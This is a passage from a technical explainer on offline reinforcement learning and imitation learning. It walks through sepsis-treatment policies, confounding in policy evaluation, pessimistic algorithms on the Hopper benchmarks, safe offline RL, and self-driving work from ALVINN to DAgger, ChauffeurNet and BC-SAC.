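They train two value models without discounting. One model, Q_D, gets −1 when a patient dies and zero otherwise. The other, Q_R, gets +1 when a patient survives and zero otherwise. If Q_D were exact, −Q_D(s, a) would be the lowest achievable risk of death after treatment a, assuming the best possible care from then on. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy is secure, in their sense, if it satisfies

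π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

For example, if a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best later care, a policy should choose it at most 20% of the time. The networks make errors, so Fatemi and colleagues flag a state or treatment only when both networks' values fall below chosen thresholds.

The method's analysis of sepsis records suggested that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, in some cases a full day before death. Its estimates also showed serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before doctors intervened. Such an early warning could be useful even if the algorithm cannot determine what the doctor should do next.

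The method still depends on which deaths are in the records. In the table of 400 patients, the one untreated patient survived, so Q_D for no treatment would be zero and the rule would not limit it. The rule would allow high doses for at most 40% of patients and low doses for at most 37%. A policy limited to these three options would have to leave at least 23% of the sickest patients untreated, the most dangerous choice. The thresholds make this less likely in practice, since a doctor could ignore the rule for treatments that neither model flags. But the lack of a warning about a rare treatment is not evidence that it is safe.

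Confounding can also produce false warnings. If the records don't fully reflect how ill patients are, the method may attribute some of the deaths to large doses, much as PREDICT made blood-pressure drugs look harmful.

### Apparent gains from confounding

Park and colleagues tested whether the records contain enough information about the effects of treatment. Using hourly data on 33,779 patients, they trained models to predict how much sicker or healthier each patient would be 6, 12 and 18 hours later. Adding the doses that doctors gave in the meantime barely improved the predictions. Shuffling the doses between patients or setting them all to zero also made little difference.

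This was not because doctors always gave the same dose in the same state, since a model trained to predict their doses did poorly. The doses varied, but with no clear effect on what happened next. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have failed to use the doses well. If the models did use them well, a sepsis algorithm has only a weak signal to learn from, and even a small bias could outweigh it.

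A study of stroke patients shows how such a bias can look like progress. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used the records of 44,894 patients in South Korea to learn which drugs to give against blood clots. Importance weights were useless here, because the effective sample was only 0.21% of the data. Rhee instead used *fitted Q-evaluation*, which estimates a policy's value by repeatedly fitting a model to the target

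r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the treatment the new policy would give there. This method can use every patient's history. But if no doctor gave that next treatment, the target contains a guess.

The reward was based mainly on each patient's disability after three months, with a penalty for getting worse in the first days. The learned policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), a statistically convincing but small gain, equal to about 6% of one point on a seven-level disability scale.

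Rhee then trained another model to predict each patient's outcome from facts recorded before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the reward. The gain fell to 0.0025, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With disability after one year as the outcome, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

In principle, this subtraction should not have changed the difference between the two policies' values. Both policies treat the same patients, so subtracting a number fixed before treatment should lower both values equally. The difference shrank, which suggests the original evaluation had credited the policy with some of the effects of how ill patients were at the start. Rhee warns that the adjustment can also remove some real benefit, perhaps up to 27% of it, but adding that back would not restore the original gain.

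A common check for confounding, the *E-value*, did not detect the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Here it was about 18, which normally indicates a very robust finding. But stroke severity was in the records. The evaluation had failed to separate its effect from the effect of treatment, and the E-value doesn't test for that kind of error.

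Rhee recommends checking the effective sample size, adjusting the reward in this way, and confirming any gain with a method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Three widely cited papers, including the 2018 AI Clinician paper, did not report fitted Q-evaluation or adjust their rewards, but that doesn't show that their gains were false. In the stroke data there may also have been little to gain, because doctors already followed the guidelines closely.

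### Errors from dividing time into blocks

Other errors arise when researchers prepare the records, before training begins. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops at noon, a doctor starts a vasopressor at one o'clock, and the pressure is normal from two until four. If a researcher averages the four hours, the record shows a patient with nearly normal blood pressure receiving a vasopressor. Averaging removes the order of events and mixes the effect of the treatment into the patient's recorded condition. Researchers could correct this by going back to the original times, but not by adding more patients or recording the doctor's reasons.

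*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested the effect of grouping data into fixed time blocks in a simple navigation task and a simulator of diabetes patients, where a policy's true results are known. Policies trained on the regrouped data did significantly worse in the simulators, partly because regrouping creates sequences of events that never happened to any patient. Standard off-policy evaluation could miss the decline. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* explains that this happens when researchers regroup the test data the same way as the training data, so that both contain the same distortion.

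Sun and Tang (2026) found in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that time blocks of one or two hours gave better and more stable policies overall than the conventional four. However, shorter blocks give a patient's history many more chances to depart from the new policy and drop out of an importance-weighted estimate, because a 52-hour stay contains 52 one-hour decisions but only 13 four-hour decisions.

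### Testing beyond the records

Doctors can judge some recommendations without waiting for patients' outcomes. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) presented critical care physicians with patient cases and AI advice, and compared their treatment choices with experts' ratings of the options. Experts could easily reject a policy that withholds treatment from someone in severe shock. They would have more trouble judging the AI Clinician's tendency to recommend earlier vasopressors, because specialists disagree about when to start them.

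Such questions need a prospective trial, which Komorowski and colleagues called for. A more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, still describes most of these algorithms' recommendations as hypotheses and calls for trials that measure safety before any algorithm guides treatment. Gottesman and colleagues suggest starting with small changes to what doctors already do. For instance, a trial could compare two vasopressor doses that are both common for the same kind of patient. This would remove the confounding without giving anyone a treatment that doctors have learned to avoid.

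## Offline reinforcement learning with expert data and with mixed data

Researchers can find out how well a sepsis policy works only by treating patients with it. In a simulator, they can train a policy on a fixed dataset and then run it to see how well it does. Most of the careful evidence about offline reinforcement learning therefore comes from simulated robots, such as Hopper, a one-legged figure that has to move forward as fast as it can without falling. In a simulator, researchers can also compare what an algorithm learns from an expert's data, a mediocre policy's data and a mixture of the two.

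### How the maximum picks overestimated actions

Many offline methods are based on *Q-learning*. For each recorded step, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a), the value of the recorded action, towards the target

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and the maximum is over every action a′ possible in the next state. The data supply the reward r and the next state s′, but many of the actions in the maximum may be ones that nobody took there. If the model overestimates one of them by enough, the error spreads to earlier steps, as in the sepsis example.

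In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this *extrapolation error*, a form of missing data error that can compound. They give an example with two states and two actions in which a model learns the wrong behaviour from perfect data.

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms. Pressing a button in room A earns it 1 point and moves it to room B. Walking takes it from B back to A and earns nothing. Pressing the button in room B does nothing. An expert alternates between pressing and walking, so the data include pressing only in room A and walking only in room B. With γ = 0.9, the expert's policy is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.26, from room A and 0.9 times that, about 4.74, from room B.

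Suppose a model estimates the value of an action from the nearest recorded use of that action. The model has one example of each action, so it values pressing at 5.26 and walking at 4.74 in both rooms. A robot that follows these estimates presses the button in room A, moves to room B, and keeps pressing there forever, earning 1 point in total.

This model at least values the recorded actions correctly, because its targets use only actions in the data. Q-learning's targets would also take into account the value of pressing in room B. If pressing had the same estimated value in both rooms, that value would satisfy Q = 1 + 0.9 × Q and settle at 10, nearly twice what the best policy can earn. If the estimate for pressing were always 20% higher in room B than in room A, each update would multiply the old estimate by 1.08 and add 1. After 50 updates the estimate would be above 570 and still growing.

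A robot that collects its own data would soon correct this mistake by pressing the button in room B and getting nothing. Overestimates can help such a robot by leading it to try unfamiliar actions. A robot that learns from a fixed dataset can't test the button, so its mistake goes uncorrected.

### A million steps from an expert

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions with high estimated values. They trained it offline on three Hopper datasets. The first contained a million steps by an expert, and the second contained a million steps by an agent still learning, with large random changes to its actions to add variety. For the third, they trained two agents at the same time on identical data, but only one controlled the robot.

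In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. With the expert's data, it quickly began choosing actions the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. Its estimates were still unstable with the second dataset, which was more varied. In the third comparison, both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the one that never acted did worse in every trial, apparently because it could not test the actions it overrated.

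The same algorithm learned well from 5,000 steps of random actions in two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that random actions can cover tasks this small. Q-learning can therefore learn more from bad data with good coverage than from a million steps of excellent data.

Their solution, BCQ, limits the choice of actions. One network proposes actions like those in the data, another adjusts them slightly, and a value model picks the best. BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that collected the data in every task tested. In one test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, while behaviour cloning did poorly. With clean expert data, behaviour cloning did best, and BCQ got worse when it was free to move further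 from the recorded actions.

They also tried training up to ten value networks and choosing actions to which the networks gave similar values. This kept the estimates stable, but the agent still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ. Networks trained on the same data can apparently give similar values to an action that isn't in it.

### Scores on expert, medium and mixed data

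D4RL, a collection of datasets released in 2020, made such comparisons routine. It has five Hopper datasets. The "random" one comes from an untrained policy, "medium" from a partly trained one and "expert" from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" contains the attempts a policy made while it was learning, and "medium-expert" combines the medium and expert data.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained several algorithms on these datasets. The table shows how many steps, out of a maximum of 1,000, Hopper lasted on average before it fell or otherwise lost control. CQL and ATAC are offline algorithms designed to avoid extrapolation error. The results are dated, but they show how much the best method depends on the data.

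| Hopper dataset | Runs in the data | Behaviour cloning | CQL | ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22 | 93 | 48 | 79 |
| Medium | 457 | 541 | 851 | 808 |
| Medium-replay | 197 | 345 | 802 | 1,000 |
| Medium-expert | 622 | 542 | 801 | 930 |
| Expert | 973 | 998 | 907 | 999 |

With expert data, cloning did as well as ATAC and better than CQL. In the medium-replay data, the average run ended after 197 steps. ATAC still learned a policy from this data that stayed up for the full 1,000 steps, nearly three times as long as the cloned policy. Cloning copies good and bad attempts alike, whereas ATAC and CQL can use the rewards to tell them apart.

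CQL's scores on Hopper follow a similar pattern. On D4RL's scale, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, CQL scored 85 with medium data, 80 with medium-replay and 89 with medium-expert, but only 3 with random data. Hopper is too hard for random actions to reach most of the states that matter.

### Pessimism as a penalty

CQL and ATAC both rely on pessimism, which in its simplest form subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Che explains that this penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action appears in a given state. An action seen four times therefore gets a penalty about 50 times as large as one seen 10,000 times.

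Counting doesn't work for a robot whose joints are never in exactly the same position twice. *Conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, instead adds a penalty to the training loss, which in a basic version is

α × E[Q(s, a)] + ½ × E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The second term is the usual Q-learning loss, averaged over the recorded actions. The first averages Q over actions drawn from another policy, μ, usually one that favours actions with high estimated values. Minimising the total therefore pushes down the estimates for those actions, and α sets how hard. If the model can give every state and action its own value, the result is

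Q(s, a) = target − α × μ(a | s) / π_E(a | s)

where π_E(a | s) is how often the action appears in the data for that state. Suppose α is 1 and μ picks an action half the time. If 80% of the recorded actions in that state are the same one, its estimate falls by about 0.6. If only 1% are, it falls by 50. If the action never appears, no data counteract the penalty, and the estimate keeps falling for as long as μ picks the action. A common version of CQL also raises the estimates for recorded actions, so that the penalty affects mainly the others.

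In the two-room example, this would lower the value of pressing in room B until walking looked better. It works only if the model can distinguish the rooms. A model that gave pressing the same value in both rooms would also undervalue it in room A, where pressing is correct.

ATAC uses another kind of pessimism. It judges each policy by the least favourable value model that still roughly fits the data.

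### What a coverage guarantee promises

Pessimism makes it possible to prove that a learned policy will do well even if the data cover only one good policy. Under strong assumptions about how rewards and transitions depend on known features, Che reports that the learned policy can be worse than the covered one by at most an amount proportional to C/√n. Here C is the covered policy's largest coverage ratio, and n is the amount of data.

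If the covered policy takes some action ten times as often as it appears in the data, C is at least 10, and making the bound as tight as it is for C = 1 requires at least 100 times as much data. If the policy takes an action that never appears in the data, C is infinite and the bound is useless. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such results, Steier (2025) notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and not using the policy if coverage is poor.

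With expert data, the learned policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the expert on average, starting where the expert's runs start. This puts almost no limit on what the policy does in a state it reaches by accident. Suppose a learned driving policy slides onto the verge of the cliff road once in 10,000 trips and then does something that loses 100 points. This lowers its average by only 0.01 points per trip, so a policy guaranteed to come within 0.1 points of the expert could still behave this badly on the verge. If ice later makes the slide happen once in ten trips, the same behaviour lowers the average by 10 points per trip. The guarantee no longer applies, because it holds only when the road behaves as it did in the data.

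### When noisy data beat an expert

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare bounds on how far each method can fall short of the best policy. They scale rewards so that no run can earn more than 1 point. If |S| is the number of states, H is roughly how many steps ahead the rewards matter, and N is the number of recorded steps, then the bounds are, apart from constants and logarithms,

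Behaviour cloning: (C − 1) × H/2 + |S|H/N

Pessimistic reinforcement learning: √(C|S|H/N) + C|S|H/N

Here C compares the data with the best possible policy. It equals 1 if a perfect expert collected the data and nothing has changed since, and the first term for cloning then disappears. Kumar and colleagues prove that in this case no method can guarantee much better than |S|H/N, which cloning already achieves. The remaining error comes entirely from states that aren't in the data. Without some way to generalise to those states, reinforcement learning has no more information about them than cloning does.

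The comparison changes if the data are imperfect. With C = 1.5 and H = 100, the first term for cloning is 25, far above the maximum possible loss of 1, and more data would not reduce it. The bound for reinforcement learning approaches zero as N grows. With 100 states and a million steps, it is about 0.14. These are worst-case bounds, so cloned policies may do much better in practice, but they show why additional noisy data can help reinforcement learning and not cloning. C can also exceed 1 with a perfect expert, for instance if a robot starts from different positions after deployment.

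Kumar and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data can beat cloning on the same amount of expert data, especially in long tasks. For example, a driver who sometimes strays from the best route records what happens off it, which a perfect driver never does. In experiments with grid worlds, mazes, robot arms and Atari games, they found that modern offline methods can significantly outperform cloning when the data are noisy or rewards are rare.

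Reinforcement learning can have an advantage over cloning even with expert data if there are few *critical states*, where it is essential to do what the expert did. Many steering angles will get a car home on a wide, empty road, but only a few will on a narrow bridge, which makes the bridge a critical state. Reinforcement learning can learn from rewards that several actions work on the wide road, whereas cloning treats every departure from the expert's steering as an error.

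Many dangerous states are critical in this sense, so the result is of limited help with danger. On the bridge, every careful driver steers almost the same way, so the data don't show how bad the alternatives are. Noisy data would show this only if some drivers drove off the bridge, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

Some evidence favours cloning over reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues cite several studies in which cloning did better, even on imperfect demonstrations. In tests with simulated robot arms, Li and colleagues also found that cloning often beat offline methods trained with the correct rewards.

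### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The same experiments by Li and colleagues are the best evidence that a learner can sometimes avoid danger without having seen it, or even without knowing its task. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negative of the true reward, which penalises Hopper for moving forward and staying upright. With medium data, ATAC kept Hopper up for about 1,000 steps under each of these wrong rewards, compared with 808 under the true one. With random data, where the average run lasted 22 steps, ATAC kept Hopper up for 959 steps with negated rewards and 79 with true ones.

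Pessimism explains these results. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm treats leaving the data as worse than anything recorded, so it learns to stay among recorded states for as long as possible. Li and colleagues call this a *survival instinct*. They prove that such an algorithm approximately solves the problem

maximise the recorded reward, subject to staying within the data

If every way of staying within the data is good, the reward hardly matters.

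They illustrate this with a grid where an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. They stopped a recorded run early if it touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever, so the longest runs were those that reached the key. A pessimistic algorithm, which gives any run that ends early the lowest possible value, found the key with all three wrong rewards, while behaviour cloning failed.

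For this effect to occur, the algorithm must be pessimistic enough to account for situations many steps ahead that the data don't cover. The data must also cover a good policy. Finally, staying within the data must lead to good results, a condition Li and colleagues call *positive data bias*. This condition holds when the expert is close to perfect or when bad runs end early.

Data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lack this bias because its runs always last 1,000 steps however badly it moves. Staying within the data therefore doesn't distinguish good running from bad. When trained with wrong rewards, most algorithms did no better there than cloning unless the data came from an expert. Wrong rewards also did more harm with Hopper's medium-replay data, which contain many different ways to stay up. An expert who occasionally does something terrible can also remove the bias, because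 the terrible action is then in the data.

More varied data can therefore do harm if the rewards are unreliable, although the bounds suggest that it helps when rewards are correct. Leaving out disasters can then be useful. Li and colleagues deleted the final step of every fall before training with wrong rewards, because an algorithm could otherwise have fallen over and still stayed within the data.

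They then checked what this deletion did when the rewards were correct. The table gives the average number of steps Hopper lasted.

| Hopper dataset | ATAC, falls kept | ATAC, falls deleted | CQL, falls kept | CQL, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79 | 567 | 48 | 17 |
| Medium | 808 | 840 | 851 | 504 |
| Medium-replay | 1,000 | 1,000 | 802 | 116 |
| Medium-expert | 930 | 885 | 801 | 489 |
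| Expert | 999 | 1,000 | 907 | 18 |

Deleting the falls made little difference to ATAC with most datasets, and with random data Hopper stayed up seven times as long. CQL did much worse without the falls. With expert data, Hopper lasted 18 steps instead of 907, even though the rewards were correct and the expert had rarely fallen. Li and colleagues suspect that training became unstable without the signals that mark the end of a run. Whatever the cause, an algorithm described as pessimistic does not necessarily avoid dangers that are missing from its data.

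There are two other reasons for caution. Li and colleagues chose how pessimistic each algorithm should be by comparing the candidates' true scores in the simulator, which someone with the wrong rewards and no simulator could not do. Their edited data also still showed Hopper losing its balance, with only the last step missing, so the algorithm could learn where runs tended to stop. Data from an expert who never loses balance would not contain this information. The survival instinct would keep a robot close to that expert's path, but the robot would not learn how to recover if something pushed it off.

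### Deleting unsafe data

In *safe offline reinforcement learning*, each recorded step usually has a cost as well as a reward. For example, a robot might incur a cost each time it touches a hazard. The aim is to keep the total cost of a run below a limit. The standard datasets contain both safe and unsafe runs, so researchers can test what happens when they remove the unsafe ones.

Li and colleagues deleted every step with a cost from 16 datasets and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of them, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialised safe method for each task, trained on all the data, did so on 7. But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit, compared with between 0.7 and 2.5 times for the best specialised methods.

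Haroon and Fleming (2026) show in *Certified Safety Curation* that the amount deleted from an unsafe run also matters. They tested behaviour cloning on 15 tasks. The cloned policies were safe on 12 tasks when trained only on whole runs whose total cost was within the limit, but on only 2 when trained on safe short segments cut from the runs.

A likely reason is that a segment can incur no cost and still end with the robot heading straight for a hazard. A cloned policy copies the approach, and because the collision is missing from the data, it doesn't learn to turn away. ATAC can handle runs cut into segments better because it takes into account where the data stop.

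Cloning only the safe runs lowered the reward. On one running task, the average cost fell from 106 to 3, with a limit of 20, while the reward fell from 2,596 to 2,170. On a navigation task with a limit of 25, the cost fell from 37 to 13 and the reward from 17.5 to 10.4.

Haroon and Fleming's method estimates which runs are unsafe, so that they can be deleted, without needing a cost for every step. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and says which looks safer, and a model learns from these comparisons to score whole runs. The labeller also says whether each of 200 randomly chosen runs exceeded the limit. A statistical test uses those 200 answers to choose a cut-off score. The test has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the runs are unsafe.

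The certificate applies to the training data, not to the resulting policy. The method could certify the data on only four of the 15 tasks, and on the rest it used a cautious, uncertified selection. Its policies were safe on 12 tasks, as many as with full labels. Policies trained using a simpler classifier, which learned only from the 200 labelled runs, were safe on 11, so the clip comparisons added little. The benchmark's own cost function stood in for a human labeller, so the experiments don't show how well the method would tolerate human mistakes.

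### Learning from labelled danger

Other methods keep the unsafe data and learn from them. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCAL, which needs a cost label on every step. FOCAL assigns a hazard value of −1 to states without a cost and 25 to states with one. A hazard model then estimates the worst value the robot will encounter from each state if it chooses well among the kinds of action in the data. Where the model predicts that the robot can avoid all costs, FOCAL trains the policy to earn more reward. Elsewhere, it trains the policy to reduce the danger. When the robot runs, FOCAL generates several candidate actions and discards any that the hazard model predicts are unsafe.

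FOCAL's average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks in the main comparison, while cloning all the data exceeded the limit on every one. An earlier method, FISOR, was also within the limit on all 26, but earned less average reward than FOCAL in two of the three task groups. The limits allow an average cost of 5 or 10 per run, so a method can stay within them and still commit some violations. On one navigation task, FOCAL's results varied so much that at least one of the three training runs must have exceeded the limit. On two button-pressing tasks, FOCAL stayed within the limit but earned about as little reward as the worst run in the data.

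If someone deleted all the unsafe steps, every remaining state would have a hazard value of −1, and the hazard model would learn to predict −1 everywhere. It would then rate every action as safe, so FOCAL would not discard any of them. The only protection left would be FOCAL's tendency to stay close to recorded actions.

V-OCBF, described by Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) in *V-OCBF*, would lose less. It needs a function ℓ that is negative in every failure state, such as a robot's distance from the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. From the recorded runs, it learns a barrier function B based on the rule

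B(now) = min{ℓ(now), max B(next)}

where the maximum is over the actions available. B is therefore the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will reach if it acts as well as possible, and a state is safe if B is at least zero. To avoid extrapolation error, training uses only recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to safer states. When the robot runs, the method changes each planned action as little as it can while keeping the robot in the safe region. This last step requires a model of how the robot moves. Tayal and colleagues report substantially fewer safety violations than with earlier methods of safe offline learning.

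Because ℓ measures distance, it indicates danger even if no run in the data ends in a collision. A robot that passed close to a wall gets a lower value than one that stayed in the middle of the room. But ℓ doesn't measure how fast a robot can approach the wall and still stop in time. V-OCBF has to learn that from the recorded runs, and if the operators always slowed down early, its estimate for a fast approach is a guess.

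## Self-driving cars that could not recover from small errors

A robot trained only on demonstrations in which an expert stays balanced has no examples of how to regain balance. Driving researchers ran into the same problem around 1990, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a modified Chevy van. The network took in a video image of 30 by 32 pixels and chose among 30 steering directions. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to predict the person's steering from the images.

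Pomerleau pointed out in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person who stays in the middle of the road never shows how to get back there. A network trained to imitate that person would sometimes stray when it drove by itself, and its training data would have no examples of how to recover.

To solve this, Pomerleau made 14 extra images from each real one, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van appeared to be in the wrong place. He could do this accurately because he knew the camera's height and angle. He then used geometry to label each new image with the steering direction that would bring the van to the point the person had been steering towards. For example, if that point was 20 metres straight ahead, then from one metre further left it was about 3 degrees to the right.

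With these images, ALVINN learned to drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had never seen. But the shifted images showed only different positions on the same road. One network trained on a dirt road with a ditch on the right used the ditch to decide where to steer. When the van drove back the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side.

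### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how much harm such errors can do. Suppose a policy chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step in the states the expert visits, and loses 1 point for each wrong choice. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the policy would lose εT points on average over a trip of T steps.

In the worst case, however, the first mistake takes the car somewhere the expert never went, and the policy gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 points. Its probability is at most ε, so the expected cost is at most

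εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = ε × T(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of the length of the trip. The usual statement of the bound is slightly looser:

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a trip, π is the learned policy and π_E is the expert's.

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If its mistakes are independent, it will make an average of 0.06 wrong decisions in a minute, or 600 steps. If it never recovers from a mistake, so that every later decision is also wrong, the average is about 18, or 300 times as many. Over two minutes without recovery, the average is about 69, nearly four times the one-minute figure. The car's accuracy on held-out expert data would be 99.99% in every case.

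### Letting the learner make mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing data by letting the learner drive. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a policy to imitate the expert.
2. Let this policy drive, and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
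3. Ask the expert which action was right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In a variant, the expert takes control for a share of the steps that shrinks each round. This avoids collecting a lot of data on mistakes that only the first few policies make.

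The improved bound depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. After enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the lowest average error rate that any single policy could achieve on the states visited in all N rounds. If an expert needs two seconds to get back into lane, u is about 20. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the middle term for a one-minute trip is 1.2 points, compared with 36 for T²ε. The error rate may be higher than before, though, because the policy now has to handle a wider range of states. On the cliff road, where one wrong turn can be final, u is about as large as T and the advantage disappears.

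Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person demonstrated the steering. Ordinary imitation didn't improve with more demonstrated laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15. With a competing method by Ross and Bagnell, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

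In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game's future. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the data contained no examples of Mario right up against one, and policies that imitated the expert often got stuck there. More demonstrations did not help. DAgger's policies also got stuck, but the expert then labelled those positions with the actions needed to get out. The best version of DAgger travelled about 3,030 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

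The drawback is that the learner must enter bad states while an expert labels them. This is safe in a racing game, where a kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it, but driving a real car off a cliff would destroy the car and could kill an expert riding in it. The labelling is also laborious, and *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes that this limits how far the method can scale.

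### Thirty million examples were not enough

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network that Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, trained on about 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to about 60 days at the wheel. The network's input was a drawing of the scene from above, with the road, traffic lights and other vehicles marked, so it did not have to learn to detect these itself. Even so, the version trained only by imitation got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it.

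Bansal and colleagues made the missing examples by editing the recorded ones. They moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees at that point, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original destination. They removed curves too sharp to drive but kept those that hit something or left the road. Each edited example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

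They also added losses that penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects or the area off the road. On the original data, the collision loss would soon have stopped having an effect, because a network that has learned to follow expert paths predicts no collisions. With the edited paths, the network still predicted some collisions that the loss could penalise.

But the model should not copy an edited path that hits a parked car, and the imitation loss still trained it to do so. To reduce this conflict, Bansal and colleagues tried halving the weight of the imitation losses and, separately, ignoring those losses on a random half of the examples. They compared the resulting models in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation.

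| Training | Recovered from a bad position in the lane | Hit the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Never | About half the time |
| Edited paths added | Half the time | About half the time |
| Edited paths and new losses | Half the time | About half the time |
| The same, with imitation losses halved | Always | About half the time |
| The same, with imitation losses ignored on half the examples | Always | 10% |

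Edited paths therefore taught the car some recovery, but it learned to avoid the parked vehicle reliably only when its training sometimes left out imitation entirely. In some variations the car started so fast that even a perfect driver might have crashed. When the last model came up behind a slow car at high speed, it sometimes tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. The model with halved imitation losses did better there.

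On 10,000 held-out examples of expert driving, the imitation-only model predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final model did. Anyone choosing between them by this test would have picked the model that never recovered. Bansal and colleagues also ran the final model on a real car, where it handled turns and stop signs. They said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

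ChauffeurNet describes another fault that expert data had hidden. The network could see the car's recent movements, and since experts brake before a stop sign, it could learn to stop only when the car was already slowing down. Such a network would not start braking when it drove the car itself. Hiding the past movements in half of the training examples fixed this.

### Adding rewards for staying safe

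Bansal and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might be needed for rare and difficult situations. A later Waymo team tried it. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their method, BC-SAC, trains a policy in simulation to maximise

expected total reward + λ × log-probability of the expert's actions

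plus a term that keeps its actions varied. In familiar situations both parts guide the policy. In a situation the experts never reached, only the reward does.

The reward covers only safety. The car starts to lose points when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, so it can learn about danger without crashing. The rest of normal driving would be hard to write down as a reward, so the car learns it by imitation.

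Lu and colleagues identified difficult segments by training a classifier to predict which ones a Waymo planning program would crash or nearly crash on if it drove them again. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of segments. A segment counts as a failure if the car collides with anything or leaves the road, and progress is the distance the car covers relative to the distance the human driver covered. MGAIL is an imitation method that trains in the simulator, so its training includes the consequences of its own mistakes.

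| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than behavior cloning on the hardest segments, but MGAIL did slightly better than BC-SAC on the ordinary mix of segments. Rewards therefore helped most where expert examples were scarce.

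The choice of data mattered almost as much as the method. Cloning failed on 9.74% of the hardest segments when trained on all the data and on 5.79% when trained on only the hardest tenth. Training on only the hardest 1% raised the failure rate to 7.66%, probably because too little data remained.

BC-SAC covered only 88% of the distance the human drivers did, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. But Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car go noticeably further without much loss of safety.

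### When long trips do not matter

People use cloning for very long tasks, including language modelling, even though the T²ε bound suggests that it is a poor method for them. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that under certain conditions task length does no extra harm.

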